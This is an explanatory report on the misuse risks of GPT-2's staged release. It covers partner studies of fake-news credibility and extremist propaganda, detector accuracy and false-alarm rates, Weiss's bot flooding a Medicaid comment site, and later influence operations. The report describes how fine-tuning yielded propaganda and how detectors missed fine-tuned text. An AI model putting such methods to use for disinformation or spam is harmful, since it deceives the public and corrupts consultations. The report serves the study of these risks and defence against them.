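# GPT-2's misuse potential: what research found during and after the staged release

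## What did OpenAI fear, and how did it release GPT-2?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an AI laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. Over the next nine months, OpenAI published increasingly large versions while outside researchers studied the ones it was still withholding. It published the full model on 5 November 2019. Laboratories had kept models and code private before. In a podcast interview on launch day, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Miles Brundage, then on OpenAI's policy team, said the difference was that OpenAI openly gave misuse as its reason, in order to start a debate.

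### The model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. To write, the program assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training text was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company collected pages linked from the forum site Reddit and kept only links with at least three points of "karma" from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading.

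GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns: 124 million (124M), 355M, 774M and 1.5 billion (1.5B). Early documents give 117M and 345M for the two smallest, which a note in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository attributes to an error in the original counts. The 1.5B version was a direct enlargement of GPT, an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data.

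GPT-2 struck people in 2019 because it could stay on a subject for several paragraphs. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a text that named the species, introduced a biologist from the University of La Paz and described the valley where he had found the animals. Cockburn (2019) reported for the Independent, in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, that this sample took ten attempts. OpenAI said that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that the training data covered heavily, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and fewer on technical or obscure ones. The failures included repetition, sudden changes of topic and impossible events such as fires burning under water. Vincent (2019) tried the model for The Verge and thought most of its output was easy to recognise as non-human, as described in *OpenAI’s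 New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*.

This unevenness matters for misuse because a person who can throw away nine bad drafts gets much better text out of GPT-2 than an automatic system that posts everything it generates.

The model could also do things that nobody had trained it to do. It could translate a little French, apparently because the web pages contained some French quotations with English translations beside them. It could summarise articles and answer trivia questions, though less well than specialised programs. OpenAI's researchers told Vincent that they could not fully say what else it had learned, and gave this as one reason for caution.

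### The feared misuses

In the February post OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could imagine, and added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate:

- writing misleading news articles;
- impersonating other people online;
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

People were already doing all four by hand, but OpenAI worried that text generators, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. Vincent gave the example of Russia and Saudi Arabia, which already employed thousands of online propagandists and could multiply their output with such a tool. The text would also be new each time, so a filter looking for copied messages would miss it. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that he thought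 it was a mistake to judge the social effect from the quality of a single sample, because a trained model is easy to copy and GPT-2 could write far faster than any person.

Some of the concern came from OpenAI's own trials. Jack Clark, its policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* that soon after testing began, the team found that GPT-2 could generate "malicious-esque content quite easily". OpenAI had also tried fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of texts so that it imitates them. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a product review for a given star rating and category. This was about the closest the February post came to demonstrating misuse, and the other misuses it listed were forecasts. Clark also spoke about future risks. Datanami (2019), a trade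 publication, quoted him as saying that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda once it matured, which he estimated would take "one or two years".

OpenAI feared partly what GPT-2 could do and partly what its successors could do. Clark told Vincent that language models were less mature than deepfakes, but close enough to justify care. Deepfakes, which are faked videos, had spread after developers released the underlying software openly. Clark hypothesized that the world would be safer if people discussed such dangers before they arrived.

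### "Too dangerous to release"

In the post, OpenAI wrote that it was "not releasing the trained model" because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It did publish the 124M version the same day, with a technical paper and the code for generating text, but held back the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

The press used stronger language than OpenAI did. The headline of Cockburn's article attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the model's creators, but the OpenAI statements he quoted below it were milder. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) still quoted the phrase as OpenAI's own declaration. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a version of it an "overwrought headline" and quoted OpenAI's actual wording alongside it.

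OpenAI does not seem to have used the phrase. The word "dangerous" does not appear in the February post or in the company's May, August and November updates. Staff were no more dramatic in their launch-day interview with 80,000 Hours, where Amanda Askell of the policy team said "we don't feel comfortable releasing the model".

The headline is a defensible paraphrase, since OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse, but it leaves out how tentative the decision was. OpenAI called it an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected the barrier to be temporary, because some researchers could rebuild the model on their own. The company hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk.

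OpenAI also contributed to the tone of the coverage. Clark compared the announcement to a manufacturer starting a press campaign by admitting that its new lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most companies would not start by announcing a flaw, but he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI did so on purpose. It knew that journalists thought the harmful side of AI was under-reported, and it wanted to see whether a better discussion would follow.

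### The staged release

The larger versions followed in three steps.

| Date (2019) | Version | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774M | First version of a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
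| 5 November | 1.5B | Updated report, a stronger detector |

OpenAI named this approach "staged release", which meant publishing the smaller versions of a model first and the larger ones later, with study in between. The name and the plan date from May. In February the company had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review (2019) described the May announcement as a revision of its stance. OpenAI seems to have withheld the model first and then worked out how to release it, although *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's later report, presents staged release as its course from the start.

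OpenAI released the smaller models first because it expected the risk of misuse to rise with size, as larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, and because experience with a small model could inform the decision about the next one. In the first interval, from February to May, OpenAI could watch what people did with the 124M version and how quickly others were catching up. When it published the 355M version, it judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for 124M but substantially lower than for 1.5B, and it believed that many groups could already train a similar model. It also considered how much human help a model needed to produce usable text, how strong the demand was for harmless uses, and what misuse it might not be seeing. It admitted it was still uncertain about some of these factors.

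From May to August, OpenAI shifted its emphasis to defence. In May it published roughly 250,000 sample outputs for each combination of model and settings. Outside researchers could use these to build detectors, programs that estimate whether a text is synthetic (written by a model), without having the larger models themselves. OpenAI also began giving selected partners access to the 774M and 1.5B versions, and it had planned a fuller analysis for the six-month mark.

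The period before the final release came closest to being a test that could have blocked the full model. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the 1.5B version in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version could change the plan. It did not say how serious a finding would have to be. By November other developers had published larger language models, which weakened the case for holding this one back. OpenAI said it had still kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process".

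Solaiman and colleagues also hoped the full nine months would give the general public time to get used to a world where it is prudent to mistrust written text a little more.

### The partners

Four research groups studied the larger versions under OpenAI's partnership scheme:

- Cornell University examined how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2.
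- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and whether a detector built for one model works on another.
- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", inputs chosen to bring out a model's leanings on matters such as race and gender.

Partners could sign a non-commercial legal agreement and receive the model for their own research, generate text through a secure interface, or do both. Solaiman and colleagues summarised the standard agreement. A partner could use the model only for approved purposes and could not pass it on. It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited,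 while OpenAI's was narrowly capped.

These terms make sense for a company trying to keep its model from leaking. They also mean that the partner studies were not fully independent, because OpenAI chose the evaluators and could review what they wrote. Researchers from the Cornell project and from CTEC also co-wrote OpenAI's own report. There is little sign that this softened the results, however, since the Cornell and CTEC findings that OpenAI published were evidence against the view that GPT-2 was harmless.

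### The November findings

With the 1.5B version OpenAI published five findings from the nine months:

1. People find GPT-2's text convincing.
2. Extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda.
3. Detecting synthetic text is difficult.
4. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".
5. The field needs standards for studying bias in language models.

The items on the list concern different questions, so they don't give a single verdict on whether the caution was justified. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to settle whether GPT-2 could write convincing news or propaganda. To learn whether anyone used it that way, they need evidence of what people did. A model may be able to do harm but attract no one who wants to use it, perhaps because human writers are cheap enough or the software is too awkward. And if synthetic text is hard to detect, a lack of evidence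 for misuse is less reassuring than it sounds.

Whether OpenAI was right to wait depends on what it could reasonably have known in February 2019. Nine months with little apparent harm prove neither that the precaution was unnecessary nor that the delay kept anyone safe. People who were there still disagree. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, objected to the company's retelling of the episode. He denied that the caution had rested on outdated assumptions about how AI would develop, and recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it at the time. His larger complaint was that the company was coming to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

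## What did the partner studies find GPT-2 could do?

Two of OpenAI's partner groups tested whether GPT-2 could cause the kind of harm the company feared. Researchers at Cornell found that it could write news stories that most readers called credible, but reading one did not change people's political views. CTEC, the terrorism research centre, found that a fine-tuned GPT-2 could write extremist propaganda that mostly kept to one ideology. CTEC did not test whether the propaganda persuaded anyone.

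### Hand-picked news stories

The Cornell work became a journal article, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), which reported three survey experiments. The first, in the summer of 2019, started from a New York Times article about North Korea's protest over a cargo ship that the United States had seized. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences and let it write the rest. To imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time, they then kept only the best results, three or four out of every 20 according to Solaiman and colleagues. They threw out stories with bad grammar, obvious factual errors or sudden changes of subject.

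About 500 people per model size took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read either the original article or one of GPT-2's versions and rated it very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible. About 66% found the 355M stories credible, clearly fewer than for the original. About 75% found the 774M and 1.5B stories credible, roughly the same as for the original, and one 774M story scored higher than the original.

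The stories were worse than a reader would guess from these numbers. In their methodological appendix (2020), Kreps and colleagues give examples of the errors they meant to filter out. One story put a real congressman in charge of a committee that does not exist, and another explained "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors still appear in the 355M stories that the appendix lists as shown to readers. One of the 774M stories reported that South Korea had approved the export of ten ballistic missiles to North Korea. Such errors apparently did not put most readers off.

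There are two reasons to be careful with the claim that GPT-2 matched the Times. A quarter of readers did not find the real article credible either, so it was a fairly low standard to match. And with about 100 readers per text, a difference between two texts had to be around 12 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a modest gap between GPT-2 and the newspaper could have gone undetected.

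### Partisan stories and warnings

In September 2019 the researchers tested a more divisive subject, a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. They randomly assigned 1,506 people to read one of nine texts. Three were real articles, from HuffPost on the left, the Associated Press in the centre and Fox News on the right. Three were continuations that the 1.5B model generated from the first sentences of those articles, again chosen for quality. The other three were the same continuations with a warning on top.

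The researchers did not label the real articles with their outlets, but people still recognised their own side. According to a summary by Kreps and colleagues for the American Political Science Association, Democrats found the real HuffPost article most credible and Republicans the real Fox article. The warning's effect also depended on politics. Republicans readily marked down the HuffPost-style story when it carried the warning. The warning also lowered Democrats' trust in that story, but it made no difference to their view of the Fox-style one, which they hardly believed to begin with.

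The warning told readers that the article might contain doctored images, false attributions, AI-generated content and false information meant to make them angry, so it is hard to tell which part they were reacting to. Many people would distrust a human-written article with that warning too, and the experiment didn't test this by putting the warning on a real article.

None of the stories changed people's views on immigration levels or their support for a border wall. The real articles had no effect either, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 was less persuasive than a journalist. Americans had firm views on the wall in 2019, and each person read only one story, once. The groups were also small, with about 170 people per text, so a comparison of any two texts could reliably detect only a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more, which would be large for a single news story.

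### Stories without hand-picking

In October 2019 the researchers tested unselected output, because someone flooding the internet with fake news would not read every story first. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the North Korea article. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences, but did not reject any story. The researchers then drew 200 stories per model at random and showed each to a different reader.

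This time the researchers measured credibility with an index. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then rescaled the sum of the three ratings from a range of 3 to 12 to a range of 1 to 10, which amounts to subtracting 2. A score of 6.91 therefore means a sum of 8.91, or an average of 2.97 per question, where 3 stood for "somewhat" believable, accurate or clear.

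| Version | Mean credibility index (1 to 10) | Average rating per question (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The average reader found even raw output from the largest model somewhat credible, partly because of how people judge stories. Solaiman and colleagues report that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy, and that readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. In their written comments, some readers judged the story by whether it sounded like something President Trump would do. Others were harder to fool, including one who pointed out that a story from the 355M model had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars.

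The difference between the 355M and 774M models was statistically significant, but the difference between the 774M and 1.5B models was not. Anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news had been able to download the 774M model since August, so OpenAI had to decide how much worse the problem would get if it also released the 1.5B model. Kreps and McCain concluded in their October write-up for OpenAI that the largest model did not have a "significantly higher capability for misuse".

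That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The reliability statistics in the appendix imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With 200 readers per model, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from 774M to 1.5B runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true gain could have been zero or nearly as large as the 0.65 points between 355M and 774M. To detect the observed gap of 0.19 points reliably, the researchers would have needed around 1,600 readers per model. They said the difference would presumably become significant with more respondents.

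They also noticed that the 1.5B model got more of the highest scores. Of its 200 readers, 38 gave it a 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774M model. This difference could easily be chance, but if real it would help a propagandist who picks the best drafts. The first experiment offers some reassurance, because it compared hand-picked stories and found no clear advantage for the 1.5B model. Together, the two experiments suggest that the improvement from 774M to 1.5B was most likely small, which is a reasonable argument for releasing the 1.5B model once the 774M model was out. They provide much less evidence about whether it was safe to release the 774M model, where the measured jump was more than three times as large.

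### Could readers tell that a machine wrote it?

In their journal abstract, Kreps and colleagues conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI-written from human-written text. But they asked readers whether the story was credible, not whether a person or a machine had written it. A reader may distrust a human journalist, or believe a story while suspecting that software produced it. The abstract of their 2020 preprint called the first experiment a test of "human detection". The journal version changed this to "human perceptions" but kept the conclusion that people largely can't distinguish the two kinds of text.

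Solaiman and colleagues describe a separate study by Ippolito and others that asked people to guess whether a human or a machine wrote a passage. Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance. University students did much better after going through several examples as a group, so the difficulty seems to be partly a lack of practice.

In written comments from the third experiment, many readers said they could not follow the story's logic and several suspected "fake news", but none suggested that a machine had written it. In 2019 the possibility does not seem to have occurred to them. That would be enough for most of the misuses OpenAI listed, because a spammer or propagandist only needs readers who aren't checking whether a machine wrote the text.

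Other features of the study could have pushed the ratings either way:

- Every story opened with one or two real sentences by a professional journalist, which lent the rest some credibility. A propagandist could use the same trick, but the ratings do not show how GPT-2 would do from a bare headline.
- The participants were more female, more Democratic and better educated than Americans in general. Kreps and McCain thought this would make them more alert to errors, so that the public might be easier to fool. The second experiment supports them a little, since people with a college degree were generally less credulous.
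- Brundage worked for OpenAI, and OpenAI gave the researchers early access under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds, and the data and code are public, so others can check the analysis.

The researchers made more cautious claims about persuasion than about detection. In their summary, they wrote that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the topics they studied. They thought text tailored to particular groups might be more persuasive, and pointed to Russia's apparent targeting of racial and ethnic groups in the 2016 US election.

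### Extremist propaganda

CTEC considered a different threat. Extremists often try to take over the comments under popular videos and posts. Their comments only have to respond roughly to the original post and carry the right ideology, not pass for New York Times articles. In its October 2019 report, which Solaiman and colleagues reprinted in full, CTEC named two purposes such text could serve: introducing possible recruits to an ideology, and signalling to existing members by dropping extreme material into ordinary conversations.

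Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, then gave every copy the same neutral opening about the greatest danger facing the world and let it continue. They fed the last sentence of each output back in as the next prompt, three times, and joined the pieces into one longer text. This produced about 50 texts per ideology, and the models wrote several dozen more without any prompt.

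There is no accepted way to score a text for ideology, so CTEC used two substitutes. First, it counted distinctive words, which one model used often and the others rarely. Unmodified GPT-2 wrote about many subjects, while each fine-tuned copy had picked up the vocabulary of its sources. Second, CTEC used a clustering program to sort the texts into four topics without using information about which model wrote each one. These topics largely matched the ideologies. In a further test with another clustering method, only the white supremacist texts lacked an obvious topic of their own.

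Reading the texts gave a similar picture, with some lapses. At one point, the white supremacist model produced several lines arguing against white supremacy before resuming its usual output. CTEC thought the model had learned both the arguments and the rebuttals from one of the manifestos, which quotes its opponents to rebut them. The anarchist sample in the report reads more like an ordinary opinion piece about income inequality.

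This is good evidence that someone with a modest collection of texts could make GPT-2 produce propaganda on a chosen theme, but weaker evidence about the quality of that propaganda. Word counts and clusters show that a text is on topic, and a model that simply copied long passages from its sources would do well on both. Neither measure shows whether a sympathiser would find the text convincing. Solaiman and colleagues write that CTEC confirmed that fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text seem more human, but the CTEC report they reprint contains no survey of readers and lists one as future work, with both experts on extremism and ordinary people as judges. CTEC showed what an extremist group could have done with GPT-2 in 2019, but its report gives no sign that any such group had used the model.

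### Persuasion since GPT-2

The Cornell result on opinions came from a model that could only continue a text. Newer models can follow instructions to argue for a position, and they do change minds in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had British adults read a 200-word persuasive message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Their figures imply that one message moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with the same models had an effect 41% to 52% larger. So the single reading in the Cornell experiment is probably not the whole reason opinions didn't change. GPT-2's texts were also news stories, not written to persuade, on a subject where most readers had already taken sides.

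By 2026 AI was beating skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The humans included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first experiment, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later one, AI increased real donations to charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, measured against a conversation unrelated to giving.

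The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This fits Brundage's 2019 argument that the quality of a single sample was the wrong thing to look at, though he was thinking of how much text a model could spread, not its speed within one conversation.

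Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

These participants had also agreed to talk with someone who was trying to persuade them, which people are less likely to do outside a paid study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to hidden influence by assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One bot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy when the subject came up naturally. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage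 point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further, arguing that there is still no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside such studies, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could now use it.

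## Did the feared misuse appear, and would anyone have noticed?

Nobody seems to have documented anyone using GPT-2 to do serious harm. Researchers have firmly identified its text in a student's experiment on a government website and in some openly automated Twitter accounts. All the misuses OpenAI listed in February 2019 eventually appeared, but mostly with later, better models. However, harm from GPT-2 might well have gone unnoticed in 2019.

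### How OpenAI looked for misuse

When OpenAI announced in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", it was relying heavily on what people wrote in public. Solaiman and colleagues explain that the company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also consulted security experts and talked to policymakers in defence and intelligence. It sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers:

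- people with little skill or money, who might have ideological motives or just be curious;
- people with moderate programming skills, who could build something like a spam tool;
- highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states.

OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, which require huge numbers of messages because so few succeed. A few people stated explicit plans to misuse it, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone was writing the code, and the people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. Programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord. This worried OpenAI because malicious groups organise on such sites, but it judged the immediate risk to be minimal. Discussion of misuse had declined by the mid-May release, and OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted it.

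This is fair evidence about amateurs, who often ask for help in public, but weaker evidence about competent spammers, who might use a working tool quietly instead of advertising it on a forum.

OpenAI admitted that it knew least about states and sophisticated criminals, the groups most able to misuse GPT-2. These groups are hard to monitor, and the company left most of that work to governments and specialist firms. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not name the governments or say what they had tried. It therefore limited its conclusion to the lower tiers, whose threat it described as "not as immediate as we previously thought".

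The statement also could not cover public use of the 1.5B model, because OpenAI made it on the day of that model's release. It covered nine months of public use of the 124M version, about six months of the 355M version and less than three of the 774M version.

OpenAI kept monitoring for misuse and reported its findings in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Since the burst of discussion in spring 2019, it had found fewer experiments and "no successful deployments". It had also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, and reported no discernible change in the kinds of operations that might gain from language models. According to the paper, such groups had little reason to invest in the models because nobody had shown convincingly that they were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling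 what they wrote were at an early stage. Even a bot that was coherent 99% of the time would still need a person to filter its output.

The update is better evidence than the November statement because it covers about six months in which anyone could download the full model, and it includes second-hand information about state activity. But analysts can only report on operations that somebody has discovered, and discovering an operation doesn't necessarily reveal which software wrote its text.

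### Could anyone have recognised GPT-2's text?

OpenAI's simplest detector looked at how often words and pairs of words appeared in a text. OpenAI tested it on an even mix of human and synthetic texts, so guessing would have been right half the time. The detector was less accurate on text from the larger model. At GPT-2's plainest setting for picking words, it was right 88% of the time for the 124M version and 74% for the 1.5B version. At another common setting, the figures were 97% and 93%.

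For the final release, OpenAI built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and fine-tuned it on human and GPT-2 text. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the 1.5B version. But its accuracy passed 90% only for passages of around 70 English words or more, which is longer than many social media posts.

Software can also help people spot generated text themselves. Solaiman and colleagues describe GLTR, which shows readers how predictable each word in a text is to a language model. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%, so they still misjudged more than a quarter of the texts.

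These tests mostly used text from GPT-2 as OpenAI had released it. CTEC tested Grover, a detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, on extremist propaganda that its own fine-tuned GPT-2 models had generated. Grover did much worse on this material, recognising only a small percentage of it as synthetic. A serious propagandist would probably fine-tune the model too, so this test is closer to real misuse.

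Even 95% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because on most websites people write nearly everything. Suppose a site receives 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 are synthetic, and the detector is right about 95% of each kind:

| | Flagged as synthetic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Human texts | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All texts | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

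The detector catches almost all the synthetic texts, but only 950 of the 5,900 texts it flags (16%) are synthetic. A site that deleted every flagged text would delete about five human-written texts for every synthetic one.

The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of human texts, it would raise 495 false alarms, and about two thirds of its flags would be right. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) complained in *Tortured phrases*, a study of suspicious scientific papers, that OpenAI had given an overall accuracy but no separate figures for false alarms and misses.

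This is also why CTEC still considered Grover somewhat useful. Although it missed most of the propaganda, it almost never mistook human text for synthetic text. Suppose a detector like this catches 2% of synthetic texts and wrongly flags one human text in 1,000. An account with 1,000 synthetic posts would get about 20 flags, compared with about one for an account with 1,000 human posts. The detector would be nearly useless for judging a single post, but its flags could justify investigating an account or a network.

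OpenAI recommended that websites combine text detection with human judgment and data about accounts and timing. A site can check how quickly somebody wrote a message, how many accounts share an internet address and which accounts are connected. These signals don't depend on the quality of the writing, so they would remain useful even if synthetic text became indistinguishable from human text, which OpenAI thought could eventually happen. Large platforms were already using them against human-written spam.

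Large-scale misuse of GPT-2 was therefore easier to notice than the detector results alone suggest. But a platform could have removed a network of GPT-2 spam accounts in 2019 without learning that GPT-2 had written the messages, and it would then have recorded the case as ordinary spam.

The companies that run today's models can observe how they are used in ways OpenAI could not in 2019. Anyone could run GPT-2 on their own computer, but ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can investigate the accounts behind a suspicious text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much wider operation. The operators ran a supposed expert institute in Israel, with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

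A company that can see only its own accounts will also miss part of any operation that uses other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several AI models for one operation. For example, a group that was probably Russian used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other models.

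### Where GPT-2's text turned up

The best-documented case began ten days before OpenAI's November statement. Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, wanted to know whether a program could flood a US government website with believable public comments. He chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that he fine-tuned the 124M version on comments about similar plans in other states. He then read 2,082 of the results and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

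Weiss's program submitted the comments between 26 and 30 October 2019, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the site received. Some argued that the plan would create costly paperwork, and others described invented personal experiences, such as a parent with diabetes worrying about losing cover. The site started blocking his laptop after 897 comments, but the rest still got through. After the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his so that it could disregard them.

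Weiss also asked 108 people to judge whether a person or a bot had written each of a sample of comments from the consultation. All of the participants had first passed a test on more obvious examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. This is more direct evidence about detection than Cornell's credibility surveys.

Weiss's bot comments were a demonstration, and GPT-2 certainly wrote them. He told the Harvard Gazette that he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies (*Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*, 2020). But somebody with worse intentions could have done the same. Weiss did it alone with an old laptop, free software and the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day, so holding back the larger versions was no protection. Monitoring forums would probably not have revealed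 it, since Weiss had no need to recruit anyone or share malicious code.

But people were already abusing public consultations without GPT-2. Weiss cites the 2017 consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all websites equally. Analysts used patterns in the comments to trace more than 21 million of the 22 million to programs that swapped words in and out of fixed sentences. GPT-2 would have made a similar campaign harder to recognise afterwards, but much cruder software had been enough to submit millions of comments in 2017.

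Bots using GPT-2 also appeared on Twitter, though the known examples look harmless. For *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020) collected tweets from 23 bots that imitated 17 human accounts. They attributed ten of the bots to GPT-2. These ten accounted for 3,711 of the tweets, nearly half of them from a single bot. Most of the others used older methods of generating text. The attribution is fairly firm because the researchers chose accounts whose profiles or linked code mentioned automatic text generation.

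The same choice means the collection can't show how common deceptive bots were, because someone running a secret propaganda account would not mention GPT-2 in its profile. Fagni and colleagues wrote that synthetic posts were already on social media but that there was "still no misuse episode", which is a statement about known cases.

The strongest evidence of real abuse also has the weakest link to GPT-2. Cabanac and colleagues searched for scientific papers with "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Many came from one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. The researchers ran OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector on 389 abstracts of papers that the journal had accepted within 30 days of submission. It gave 81% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from the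 same publisher, Elsevier.

A high score does not prove that GPT-2 wrote an abstract. The researchers tested the detector on 50 abstracts from respected mathematics journals. None scored 0.9 or more in the original English, but 20% did after Google Translate had turned them into Chinese and back. Of 50 Chinese abstracts translated into English, 36% scored that high. Translation software can therefore produce high scores too, though it does not easily explain the 81% on its own.

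One paper about nursing after heart valve surgery contained a garbled description of a water leak detector. Cabanac and colleagues found the original on an electronics website. The software for detecting generated text scored the original at 3.5% and the garbled version at 88%. Somebody had evidently altered an existing text, and the researchers suspected that authors were using free rewriting tools to pad their papers. Some of the papers also cited nonexistent literature or reused other people's images without credit. This was abuse of scientific publishing, but nobody has shown that GPT-2 was involved.

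The comparison with other Elsevier journals also shows the problem of false alarms. Three per cent of 139,000 abstracts is about 4,200, and an editor can't tell from the scores alone which of them are synthetic.

### The misuse that came with later models

OpenAI's recent threat reports contain examples of all four misuses it had listed in 2019. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one influence operation from Iran and one from Russia. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the Iranian operation used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. It combined misleading articles with false identities, two of the misuses OpenAI had feared from GPT-2.

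The Russian operation relied more on people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things. But much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

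The remaining two fears were abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms. OpenAI's October 2025 report mentions accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing, and the company's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several scams, including romance scams.

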